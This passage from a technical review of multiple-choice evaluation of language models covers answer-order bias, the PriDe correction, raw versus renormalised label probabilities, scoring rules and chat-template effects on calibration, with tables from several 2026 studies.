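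| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B with the options in their original order, but lower when the right answer was always A. The models chose some letters more often than others. On 1,000 questions with right answers spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

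The favoured letter differed between models, even between sizes of one model trained on the same data. Each model's preference was fairly similar across subjects. Five demonstrations usually weakened the preference but could also change which letter the model favoured. For example, LLaMA-30B was biased against C without demonstrations and towards it with them.

### A preference for the letter or for the place

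A model that often answers "A" may favour the token "A" or whatever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues call these token bias and position bias. To separate them, they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A and C from top to bottom. A preference for the letter B is then no longer also a preference for the second option. In another test, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option.

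The standard deviation of recalls (RStd) measures the imbalance. A letter's recall is the accuracy on questions whose right answer is at that letter, so RStd is zero when accuracy is the same for all letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, RStd is in percentage points and accuracy is in percent.

| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
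| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Instruction to consider the options fairly | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

Shuffling the letters left the imbalance almost unchanged, but removing them nearly eliminated it. The researchers conclude that token bias is a primary cause and that position bias exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks.

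Removing the letters also changes the scoring, however, so it doesn't isolate their effect. For open-weight models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length, and this method has its own distortions. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points on average, and for Llama-2-13B it raised RStd from 7.5 to 9.6.

Two later experiments found that position mattered more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) had three models answer legal questions from the options alone and describes their bias as "positional first and token-dependent second". *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 numbered options. The models mostly chose early ones, even when the numbering ran backwards. The main cause may therefore depend on the model, the task and the number of options.

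### PriDe: estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues propose a three-step correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. Because the letter A normally labels the first option, PriDe treats a preference for a letter and a preference for a position as a single bias.

The first is to factor the observed probabilities. Let *I* be an order of the options, *d* a letter and *o* the option that stands at *d* in that order. PriDe assumes that

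$$P_{\text{observed}}(d\mid q,I)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d)\,P_{\text{content}}(o\mid q)$$

where *q* is the question and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The prior concerns only the letters, the other factor concerns only what the options say, and neither depends on the order.

In the second step, the experimenter estimates the prior on a small share of the questions, typically 5%. Each of these is asked in *n* cyclic shifts, where *n* is the number of options and each shift moves the first option to the end. Every option then stands once at every letter. The experimenter averages the log-probabilities of each letter over the shifts:

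$$P_{\text{prior}}(d)\propto\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d\mid q,I)\Bigr)$$

The option contents add the same amount to every letter's average, so the differences between the averages reflect only the preference among letters. The mean of these estimates over the sampled questions is the prior for the remaining questions.

Finally, the experimenter asks each remaining question once and divides:

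$$P_{\text{content}}(o\mid q)\propto\frac{P_{\text{observed}}(d\mid q)}{P_{\text{prior}}(d)}$$

PriDe does not require the correct answers. Because it places each option at every letter, an uneven answer key cannot distort its estimate, though it could distort the batch average used for class labels.

The alternative is to ask each question with its options in several orders and average each option's probability across them. The table compares the computation needed for 1,000 four-option questions. The last two columns give the change on ARC-Challenge, averaged over the 20 models.

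| Method | Model runs | Change in RStd | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1,000 | – | – |
| PriDe with 5% of questions | 1,150 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| Average over 4 cyclic shifts | 4,000 | −8.6 | +5.7 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 24,000 | shown only in a chart | shown only in a chart |

PriDe achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in imbalance with 15% more computation, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. It could also make a small imbalance larger, as on ARC, where Llama-2-70B's RStd rose from 2.3 to 5.2.

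*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) helps explain why the two methods differ. Park and Lee tested 41 open-weight models and counted a question as flipping if the chosen option changed across the cyclic shifts. PriDe made the answers to flipping questions less concentrated on particular letters, but almost as many questions flipped as before. A single average prior evidently does not capture everything that changes with the order.

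Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so a stable answer is not necessarily right.

### One question in four orders

The Port of Spain question shows the assumption behind PriDe and how much a single option order can distort confidence. Suppose a model's prior is 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D. Based on content alone, it would give Trinidad and Tobago 0.50, Jamaica 0.30, and Barbados and Saint Lucia 0.10 each. Multiplying each option's prior by its content-based probability and rescaling gives these hypothetical results.

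| Options from A to D | Confidence in Trinidad and Tobago | Difference from average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Saint Lucia | 0.42 | −0.06 | Trinidad and Tobago |
| Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Saint Lucia, Barbados | 0.50 | +0.02 | Trinidad and Tobago |
| Trinidad and Tobago, Saint Lucia, Barbados, Jamaica | 0.71 | +0.24 | Trinidad and Tobago |
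| Saint Lucia, Barbados, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago | 0.28 | −0.20 | Jamaica |
| Average over the four orders | 0.48 | | Trinidad and Tobago |

The confidence from a single order differs from the mean across orders by 0.13 on average, and in the last order the model gets the answer wrong. PriDe would correct that answer. Dividing Trinidad and Tobago's 0.28 by the prior for D gives about 2.8, while dividing Jamaica's 0.33 by the prior for C gives about 1.7. Rescaling over all four options gives Trinidad and Tobago a probability of 0.50, as it would in every other order. The plain average is slightly lower, at 0.48, because averaging probabilities does not exactly undo multiplication by the prior.

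Real models fit the factorisation less neatly. When Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, it answered A in all four orders. The correct answer, "heat", had a probability of 0.44 at B, 0.44 at C and 0.32 at D, and each time the wrong option at A had the rest. Averaging over the four orders would still give "heat", because each wrong option did well only at A.

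### When the ECE hides the error

Order bias makes a model too confident in options under the letter it favours and not confident enough in the others. If right answers are spread evenly across the letters, these errors can cancel out in the expected calibration error (ECE).

In a hypothetical test of 400 questions, each letter is the correct answer 100 times. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 but chooses A too often.

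| Chosen letter | Answers | Confidence | Share right | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.10 too high |
| B, C or D | 250 | 0.70 | 76% | 0.06 too low |
| All | 400 | 0.70 | 70% | 0 |

The ECE is zero even though the confidence is wrong for both groups of answers. Four in ten of the model's "A" answers are wrong, while its confidence implies three in ten.

The cancellation ends when the answer key changes. Of the model's 150 "A" answers, 90 are right, so it correctly answers 90% of the questions whose right answer is at A but only 63% of the others. If confidence stayed at 0.70, the ECE would be 0.20 on a test with every right answer at A and 0.07 on a test with none at A. In practice, the confidence would also change with the order, as it did in the Port of Spain question.

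Errors cancel only within a bin, so both errors would count towards the ECE if the "A" answers had a confidence of 0.90 and the others had 0.60.

Randomly shuffling the options across a whole test is a weak check for this problem, because the right answers remain roughly evenly spread among the letters. Zheng and colleagues saw no clear change in RStd after shuffling. In *Mind the Gap*, five random shufflings affected the results less than the placement of the space before the letter. Placing the right answer at each letter in turn reveals more, as does comparing the model's confidence in the same option across different orders.

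### Calibration before and after averaging

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) directly measured how averaging over orders affects the ECE. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. They also simulated storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but lowers quality. The table compares single orders with the average of four cyclic shifts.

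| Model | Orders averaged | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 0.676 | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 0.579 | 54.7% | 0.032 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 0.914 | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.797 | 71.3% | 0.084 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 1 | 0.683 | 35.1% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 4 | 0.391 | 47.7% | 0.087 | 0.658 |

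ECE fell sharply in all three cases. For the two models at full precision, most of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. For Qwen3-0.6B, confidence fell by 0.097 and accuracy rose by 0.053, which together account for the full 0.150 drop in ECE.

Averaging an option's probability over different orders cannot raise a model's mean confidence. An option's average probability cannot exceed the average of the highest probabilities in the separate orders, and it is lower whenever different orders favour different options. Lowering confidence helps an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident. The 4-bit model, which chose A in 78% of cases, went from strongly overconfident to underconfident.

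Fitting a temperature on labelled questions would also lower confidence and would need only one run per question, but it would not raise accuracy the way averaging did here.

Averaging does not always produce a low ECE. *PACT* (2026), which trains models to make decisions in a single token, reports an ECE of 0.214 for its untrained base model even after averaging over four orders.

Agreement between orders is a measure of confidence that does not require access to probabilities. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the share of the four orders that gave the final answer had an AUROC of 0.705 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.795 for Qwen3-1.7B, slightly better than the confidence from one order. In *Maya a1* (2026), a model was right on 41.6% of the questions whose answer changed with the order and on 78.6% of the others. Two random orders revealed only 56% of the unstable questions with five options, while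 four orders revealed 92%.

### Newer models and longer lists

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions in every cyclic shift.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions whose answer changed | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |

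Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally accurate for all four letters, yet its answer changed on more than a fifth of the questions. Ok and colleagues show why this can happen. If every option stands equally often at every letter, then

$$\text{imbalance among chosen letters}=\text{flip rate}\times\text{skew}$$

The imbalance is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes, and the skew is the same standard deviation computed over only those questions. Many answers can change while the imbalance stays near zero if the changes do not favour any letter. RStd is also the product of the flip rate and a measure of imbalance, so a low value does not mean that the model's answers are stable.

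Asking for written reasoning had mixed effects. It reduced the share of answers that changed by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered RStd from 5.6 to 0.8, but the answer still changed on 53% of questions.

Commercial models may also give different answers when the prompt stays the same. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the options in four orders, and repeated the first order to check for this.

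| Model | Answers that differed between two identical prompts | Answers that differed between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering the options clearly affected only GPT-6 Luna, and most of that model's disagreement also appeared without reordering. GPT-6.1 Sol, which developers cannot run without reasoning, was the most stable. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions, but it placed information in different documents instead of reordering options. Neither test measured probabilities, so neither shows how order affects confidence.

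Order matters more in longer lists. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems that return a probability for each listed option, including OpenAI's Decisions API. For each system, they divided the share of questions it got right in every order they tried by its average accuracy. When the Decisions API classified users' requests, this ratio was 97.8% with four options and 44.2% with 151.

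Part of that drop comes from how it was measured. The researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so a request with 151 options had to pass 151 runs, compared with four for a request with four options. Variation between identical runs would also count against the system, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, varied a lot.

Liu and colleagues also compared eight remedies on a model of their own. Dividing out a prior, as PriDe does, and training on shuffled options both had little effect. Averaging over orders took a lot of computation for long lists. The most efficient remedy was tree attention, in which the model processes each option together with the question but separately from the other options, so their order cannot affect the result. Average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points when they applied it without retraining.

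Scoring options separately can reduce accuracy when one option refers to the others. Hanna and Feng had their four models score each option alone, using ordinary prompts instead of tree attention. On 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when the models saw the whole list.

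## Raw or renormalised probabilities: a 2026 audit of small models

Reordering the options changes how a model divides probability among the answer letters. But the letters may get only a small part of the total probability, because the reply could also begin with a word such as "The" or "Let's". Counting or ignoring the rest can change the expected calibration error (ECE) a great deal.

### Two confidences from the same four letters

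Suppose that after a four-option question a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Their total, *M*, is 0.15. The model's confidence in A is then either of two numbers:

$$p_{\text{raw}}(A)=P(A)=0.09\qquad p_{\text{norm}}(A)=\frac{P(A)}{M}=\frac{0.09}{0.15}=0.60$$

The raw label probability is the chance that the model will write A next, while the renormalised one measures how strongly the model favours A if it must choose a letter now. A program can force that choice with constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the valid labels. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would then produce A 60% of the time.

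If A is right on 60% of such questions, the ECE is zero with renormalised confidence. With raw confidence it is 0.51, because the model's reply rarely begins with an answer letter.

Raw confidence can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose another model is right 60% of the time with a renormalised confidence of 0.90, but the option letters receive only two-thirds of the total probability. Its raw confidence is 0.60 and its raw ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident by 0.30 when it chooses among the options.

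The two definitions rank the options within a question in the same order, but they can rank questions differently. If A has a probability of 0.40 on one question and the other letters share 0.10, its renormalised confidence is 0.80. If A has 0.45 on another question and the other letters share 0.45, its renormalised confidence is 0.50. The second question has higher raw confidence but lower renormalised confidence, so the AUROC can change as well.

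### How far the two definitions differ in practice

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured the difference on five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used SST-2, MNLI, AG News, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Five prompt variants per dataset gave 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, each with 500 examples. For every example, they had the model generate one token and recorded the 200 most probable candidates. They then computed the ECE with raw and with renormalised probabilities.

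The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average. The median difference was 0.065, so a minority of very large differences raised the average. The difference was above 0.05 in 54.4% of combinations and above 0.20 in 24.0%. These differences are absolute, so they do not show which definition gives the lower ECE.

| Prompt variant | Mean difference in ECE | Median | Largest | Combinations above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
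| Plain instruction | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.596 | 24% |
| Reordered instruction | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.502 | 4% |
| Three demonstrations | 0.247 | 0.204 | 0.655 | 52% |
| Changed output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 0.825 | 24% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 0.501 | 16% |

The result for three demonstrations is surprising because demonstrations usually move probability onto the labels, as Wiegreffe and colleagues found. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that probability spread over the letters in the demonstrations. That explanation is incomplete, because valid letters count towards *M*, so spreading probability among them cannot make the two definitions give different results. The probability must have gone to tokens outside the label set, perhaps to another form of the same label, such as a letter with a leading space.

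The largest difference came from Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the changed output format, where the ECE was 0.891 raw and 0.066 renormalised. A hypothetical example shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly, but on each review the two labels together hold only 0.01 of the probability, and the chosen label has 96% of that. Its confidence is then about 0.01 raw and 0.96 renormalised, which gives an ECE of about 0.89 raw and 0.06 renormalised.

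| Definition | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Renormalised | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

When raw confidence is close to zero on every example, raw ECE nearly equals accuracy, so a more accurate model would have a worse ECE.

Renormalising requires the probability of every label, but some labels may be missing from the list of candidates. The top 200 candidates included every label for 98.0% of SST-2 examples but only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro examples. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculate that the missing labels had too little probability to matter. Missing labels could be a bigger problem with a commercial API that returns 20 candidates or fewer. If A is the only answer letter on the list, its renormalised confidence is 1, however small its raw probability.

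### A scorer that read the first character

The assumption that a reply begins with its answer also distorted accuracy in the audit. On ARC-Challenge, the changed-format prompt told the model to reason step by step and give its letter on the last line. The scoring program checked the first character of the reply and then looked for a letter alone on a line. Most replies opened with a word such as "Let" or "The" and gave the letter inside a sentence, so the program marked them wrong. Under the rule as described, a reply that opened with "Because" would count as B.

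Measured accuracy was 72% to 88% lower than the average for the other four prompts. The researchers then scored the same replies in two other ways. In the first, a program searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is". In the second, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and had the model generate one more token, which could only be A, B, C or D. The table gives accuracy in percent.

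| Model | Average of other four prompts | First character | Search for a stated answer | Forced final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average, and the forced letter recovered 102.7%. The second figure exceeds 100% because Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-4B did better with written reasoning than with the other prompts. The search worked worst on Qwen2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the length limit.

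These repairs do not apply to the confidence scores. Both ECE definitions use the first token of the reply, which comes before any reasoning, so neither measures confidence in the letter the model eventually gives.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) instead read the letter's probability after the model had reasoned. The result depended on the model family. gpt-oss and Magistral gave nearly all the probability to one letter, so their confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept the probability more spread out, and their calibration was similar to or better than that of their base models.

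### Choosing an answer and choosing a format

The case for renormalising is that a model makes two choices at once when it begins a reply. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate them with the formula

$$P(A\mid x)=P(A\mid x,F)\,P(F\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *F* is the format in which the reply starts with a choice. In the opening example, *P*(*F* | *x*) is 0.15, the total probability of the letters, and *P*(*A* | *x*, *F*) is 0.60, the renormalised confidence. Their product is the raw probability, 0.09. The formula assumes that every possible reply belongs to exactly one format.

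The researchers tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and chat models trained from them. Without demonstrations, the base models looked underconfident on MMLU because they assigned little probability to the answer letters. Adding five demonstrations raised the total probability on those letters and sharply lowered the ECE.

Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, as in "Answer: (", makes a letter the natural next token even without demonstrations. With this ending, zero-shot ECE was much closer to five-shot ECE, which suggests that the demonstrations improved calibration mainly by establishing the answer format.

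He and colleagues measured confidence with raw probabilities. If they had renormalised them, some of the improvement they attribute to demonstrations might have appeared without any demonstrations.

Renormalising helps the chat models much less. They already tended to begin their answers with a letter, and they were overconfident with or without demonstrations. To find out why, He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on the simple task of picking the option that matched a given word. Some versions learned only to reply in the required format, and others learned only which option to choose.

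Training on the format kept calibration on MMLU close to that of the base model with five demonstrations. Training on the choice made the model overconfident on MMLU, even though the training task was unrelated to MMLU's subjects. The overconfidence was greatest after direct preference optimisation on pairs of replies that differed only in the option chosen. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, but they suggest that the overconfidence comes from training on the answer choice.

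Müller and colleagues found similar overconfidence after renormalising. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from five developers and restricted the output to the valid letters. Many of the instruction-tuned models gave almost all the probability to one letter, though Mistral's models were an exception. The researchers separately used *M* to choose each model's prompt from four they had written, taking the highest average *M* as a sign that the model had understood the task.

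### When the labels hold almost no probability

Renormalising discards the size of *M*, so the same confidence of 0.60 can come from labels that hold 90% of the probability or 0.001% of it. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in underspecified prompts, which neither describe the task nor list the valid labels. The review prompt from the GPT-3 experiments, with its "Input:" and "Sentiment:", is an example.

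Pecher and colleagues compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that gave instructions, on three datasets and three sizes of Llama model. With minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. They argue that choices based on values this small are more or less random. If two labels have probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001, renormalising gives the first a confidence of 0.75, but an error of slightly more than 0.00002 in either probability could reverse the choice.

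Their results support this argument on some tasks but not on others. The table covers base models with minimal prompts. It separates prompts that gave the labels more probability than average from those that gave them less. "Probability" here means the average for a single label.

| Model and task | Accuracy by chance | Probability, higher group | Accuracy | Probability, lower group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
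| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 25% | 0.031 | 52.7% | 0.00024 | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25% | 0.024 | 45.5% | 0.00046 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AG News | 25% | 0.00020 | 75.0% | 0.00002 | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SST-2 | 50% | 0.0056 | 85.5% | 0.00051 | 76.0% |

On MMLU, the prompts in the lower group were no more accurate than guessing, so any strong renormalised confidence there would be noise. On AG News, the labels had even less probability, but the model still chose correctly in about two-thirds of cases, so the ratios between those tiny probabilities evidently contained information. A low *M* is therefore a reason to check the renormalised confidence against accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the confidence is meaningless.

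Prompts with higher label probabilities were more accurate in every comparison of this kind. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. Adding instructions could raise label probabilities but lower accuracy, as it did for Llama 3.2 3B on SST-2.

| Llama 3.2 3B on SST-2 | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
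| Total probability of the two labels | 0.008 | 0.392 |
| Accuracy from label probabilities | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy from the written reply | 1.2% | 64.3% |

With minimal prompts, the model almost never wrote a usable label, although its label probabilities separated good reviews from bad ones well enough to serve as a fairly accurate classifier. The renormalised confidence applies only to classifications based on those probabilities, not to the written replies. Pecher and colleagues did not measure calibration for either.

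### First tokens that disagree with the written answer

A larger problem arises when the model's written answer differs from its most probable letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six instruction-tuned models. They told each model to give only a single letter, took the letter with the highest first-token probability and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in the written reply. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma-7B. The table gives results on MMLU.

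| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Part of the mismatch came from reading the wrong position. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter was the third token, and the Llama 2 models began with a space. Reading the later token made the results slightly more stable across prompt changes, but still less stable than the written replies. In the two models where more than half the answers differed, the written replies also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

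Refusals are another cause. Llama 2 7B refused to answer every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the first-token method recorded an answer to each one. Renormalising also hides refusals, because the renormalised probabilities of the four answer letters always add up to one.

An example in the prompt can affect the first-token answer more than the written reply. When the prompt for Llama 2 70B included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for about 85% of survey questions. When the prompt had no sample but told the model to start with a letter, the method gave C for 32.1%. The written replies were spread more evenly across the options, even with the sample.

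If a model gives C a first-token probability of 0.90 but then writes A, the 0.90 describes an answer the user never sees. An ECE of zero for the first-token choices would therefore not show whether the written answers are calibrated. The models in these two studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and the mismatch was smaller in those that followed instructions better. The newer models in the 2026 audit scored 71% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, so they must usually have written a readable letter when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

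The hidden alternative may also be uncertainty, as Porcedda (2026) suggests in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gives "True" and "False" probabilities that add up to one, but these may leave out a third share for "uncertain". In a worked example, the full shares are 0.40 for True, 0.37 for uncertain and 0.23 for False. Renormalising True and False alone raises True to 0.63.

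Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and referring the case to a person costs 45. At a probability of 0.63, acting as if the statement is true has an expected cost of 37, so a program would act. If all the uncertain cases turned out false, the expected cost would be 60, and referral would be safer. The evidence for the third share is weak, because Porcedda could not observe it directly and inferred it by fitting a curve to Jev's outputs.

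### Asking for the confidence in words

An experimenter can avoid token probabilities by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried this, and on MMLU-Pro the stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for renormalised token probabilities. An appendix gives somewhat different gaps between the two measures, but stated confidence is worse for all five models. On the easier datasets, neither measure was consistently better.

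The prompt also affected whether the model stated a number. On SST-2, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in 0.2% of cases after the plain instruction and in at least 94% after three of the other prompts. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the rate from 0.2% to 32.4%. An ECE computed only from readable replies could leave out almost the whole test.

### What a report should disclose

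The right definition of confidence depends on how the system produces its answers. Renormalised probabilities suit a program that forces the model to choose a label. If users read free-form replies, the experimenter should score those replies and check how often they agree with the most probable label. Raw probability is hard to interpret alone because it reflects both the format and the answer, so it is more informative to report *M* and the renormalised confidence separately.

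Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend that researchers state which definition they used, publish the rule that turns a reply into an answer and keep the full replies so that others can rescore them. They prefer renormalised ECE for comparisons between papers, with raw ECE also reported for at least some combinations. Results for each prompt matter too, because accuracy can vary widely between prompts. On SST-2, Mistral-7B's accuracy varied by 50 percentage points across four prompts, while the smaller Phi-4-mini's varied by only 8. A single prompt can therefore give a misleading result, and model size does not reliably indicate how sensitive a model is to the prompt.

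The entries below are for an invented test in which every question resembles the opening example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Confidence | First token, renormalised over A to D |
| Average total probability of the labels | 0.15 |
| ECE | 0.00 renormalised, 0.51 raw |
| Questions with a label missing from the returned candidates | 0% |
| Rule for reading the written reply | Last letter after "Final answer:" |
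| Written answers that match the most probable letter | 70% |

A reader who saw only the renormalised ECE would think this model was perfectly calibrated. The other entries show that it seldom begins its reply with an answer letter and that 30% of its written answers differ from those used to compute the ECE.

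## Chat templates and the text before the answer: two 2026 studies

The probability a model gives an answer letter depends partly on how likely the model is to begin its reply with a letter. That likelihood depends on the scoring context, which is all the text before the answer being scored. For an instruction-tuned model, this context normally includes the chat template, which marks who is speaking, the user or the model. Two 2026 studies varied the scoring context. The first compared models with and without the template and moved an answer from one speaker to the other. The second always kept the template for tuned models and changed the instructions around a fixed answer.

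### Tuning and the template, measured separately

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether instruction-tuned models are poorly calibrated in general or only inside the chat template. They tested six open-weight models on MMLU in three setups. In the first, the base model received the question, its lettered options and "Answer:" as plain text. In the second, the tuned model received the same plain text. In the third, the tuned model received the question as a user's message, and its reply began with "Answer:". The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities.

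| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by about 13 percentage points, and the template added about 3 more. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template. The template's effect differed greatly between models. It hurt calibration almost as much as tuning did for Llama 3.1 8B but made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B.

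The paper describes this ECE as counting the probabilities of all four options, but the results for Gemma 3 4B don't fit that description. With the template, the model had an accuracy of 58.1% and a Brier score of 0.416. A model that puts all its probability on one letter and is wrong 42% of the time has a Brier score of 0.42 over its first choices, but 0.21 over all four options. At that accuracy, the score over all four options could not exceed about 0.35. The table may therefore count only first choices. The three columns are still comparable if the researchers scored every version the same way.

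The effect attributed to the template also includes the effect of a change in wording. The plain text introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", whereas the templated version instructs the model to answer the question. The researchers also don't report whether they renormalised the letter probabilities, so part of each increase could reflect how much probability the letters received.

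Tuning does not always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models on a different task, sorting users' requests by purpose. Tuning raised ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 0.396 to 0.329, although tuning had raised it on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

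### The same answer in two speakers' turns

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are too confident in answers that appear to be their own. To test this, they had each model rate its confidence in a proposed answer, such as (B) for the Port of Spain question. In one version, the user's message contained the question and options, the model's turn contained "Answer: B", and a second message from the user asked about confidence. In the other, the user's message contained the question, the options and "Answer: B" together. The researchers proposed each of the four letters for every question, so a quarter of the proposed answers were right.

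The researchers measured confidence in three ways. The first, P(True), is the probability of the token "true" after a question about whether the answer is correct. For the second, the model is asked for a percentage, and for the third, it is asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives ECEs averaged over the six models. The last column shows how much more confidence an answer received when it appeared in the model's turn than in the user's.

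| Method | Base model | Tuned, no template | Answer in model's turn | Answer in user's turn | Extra confidence in model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.158 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.181 |
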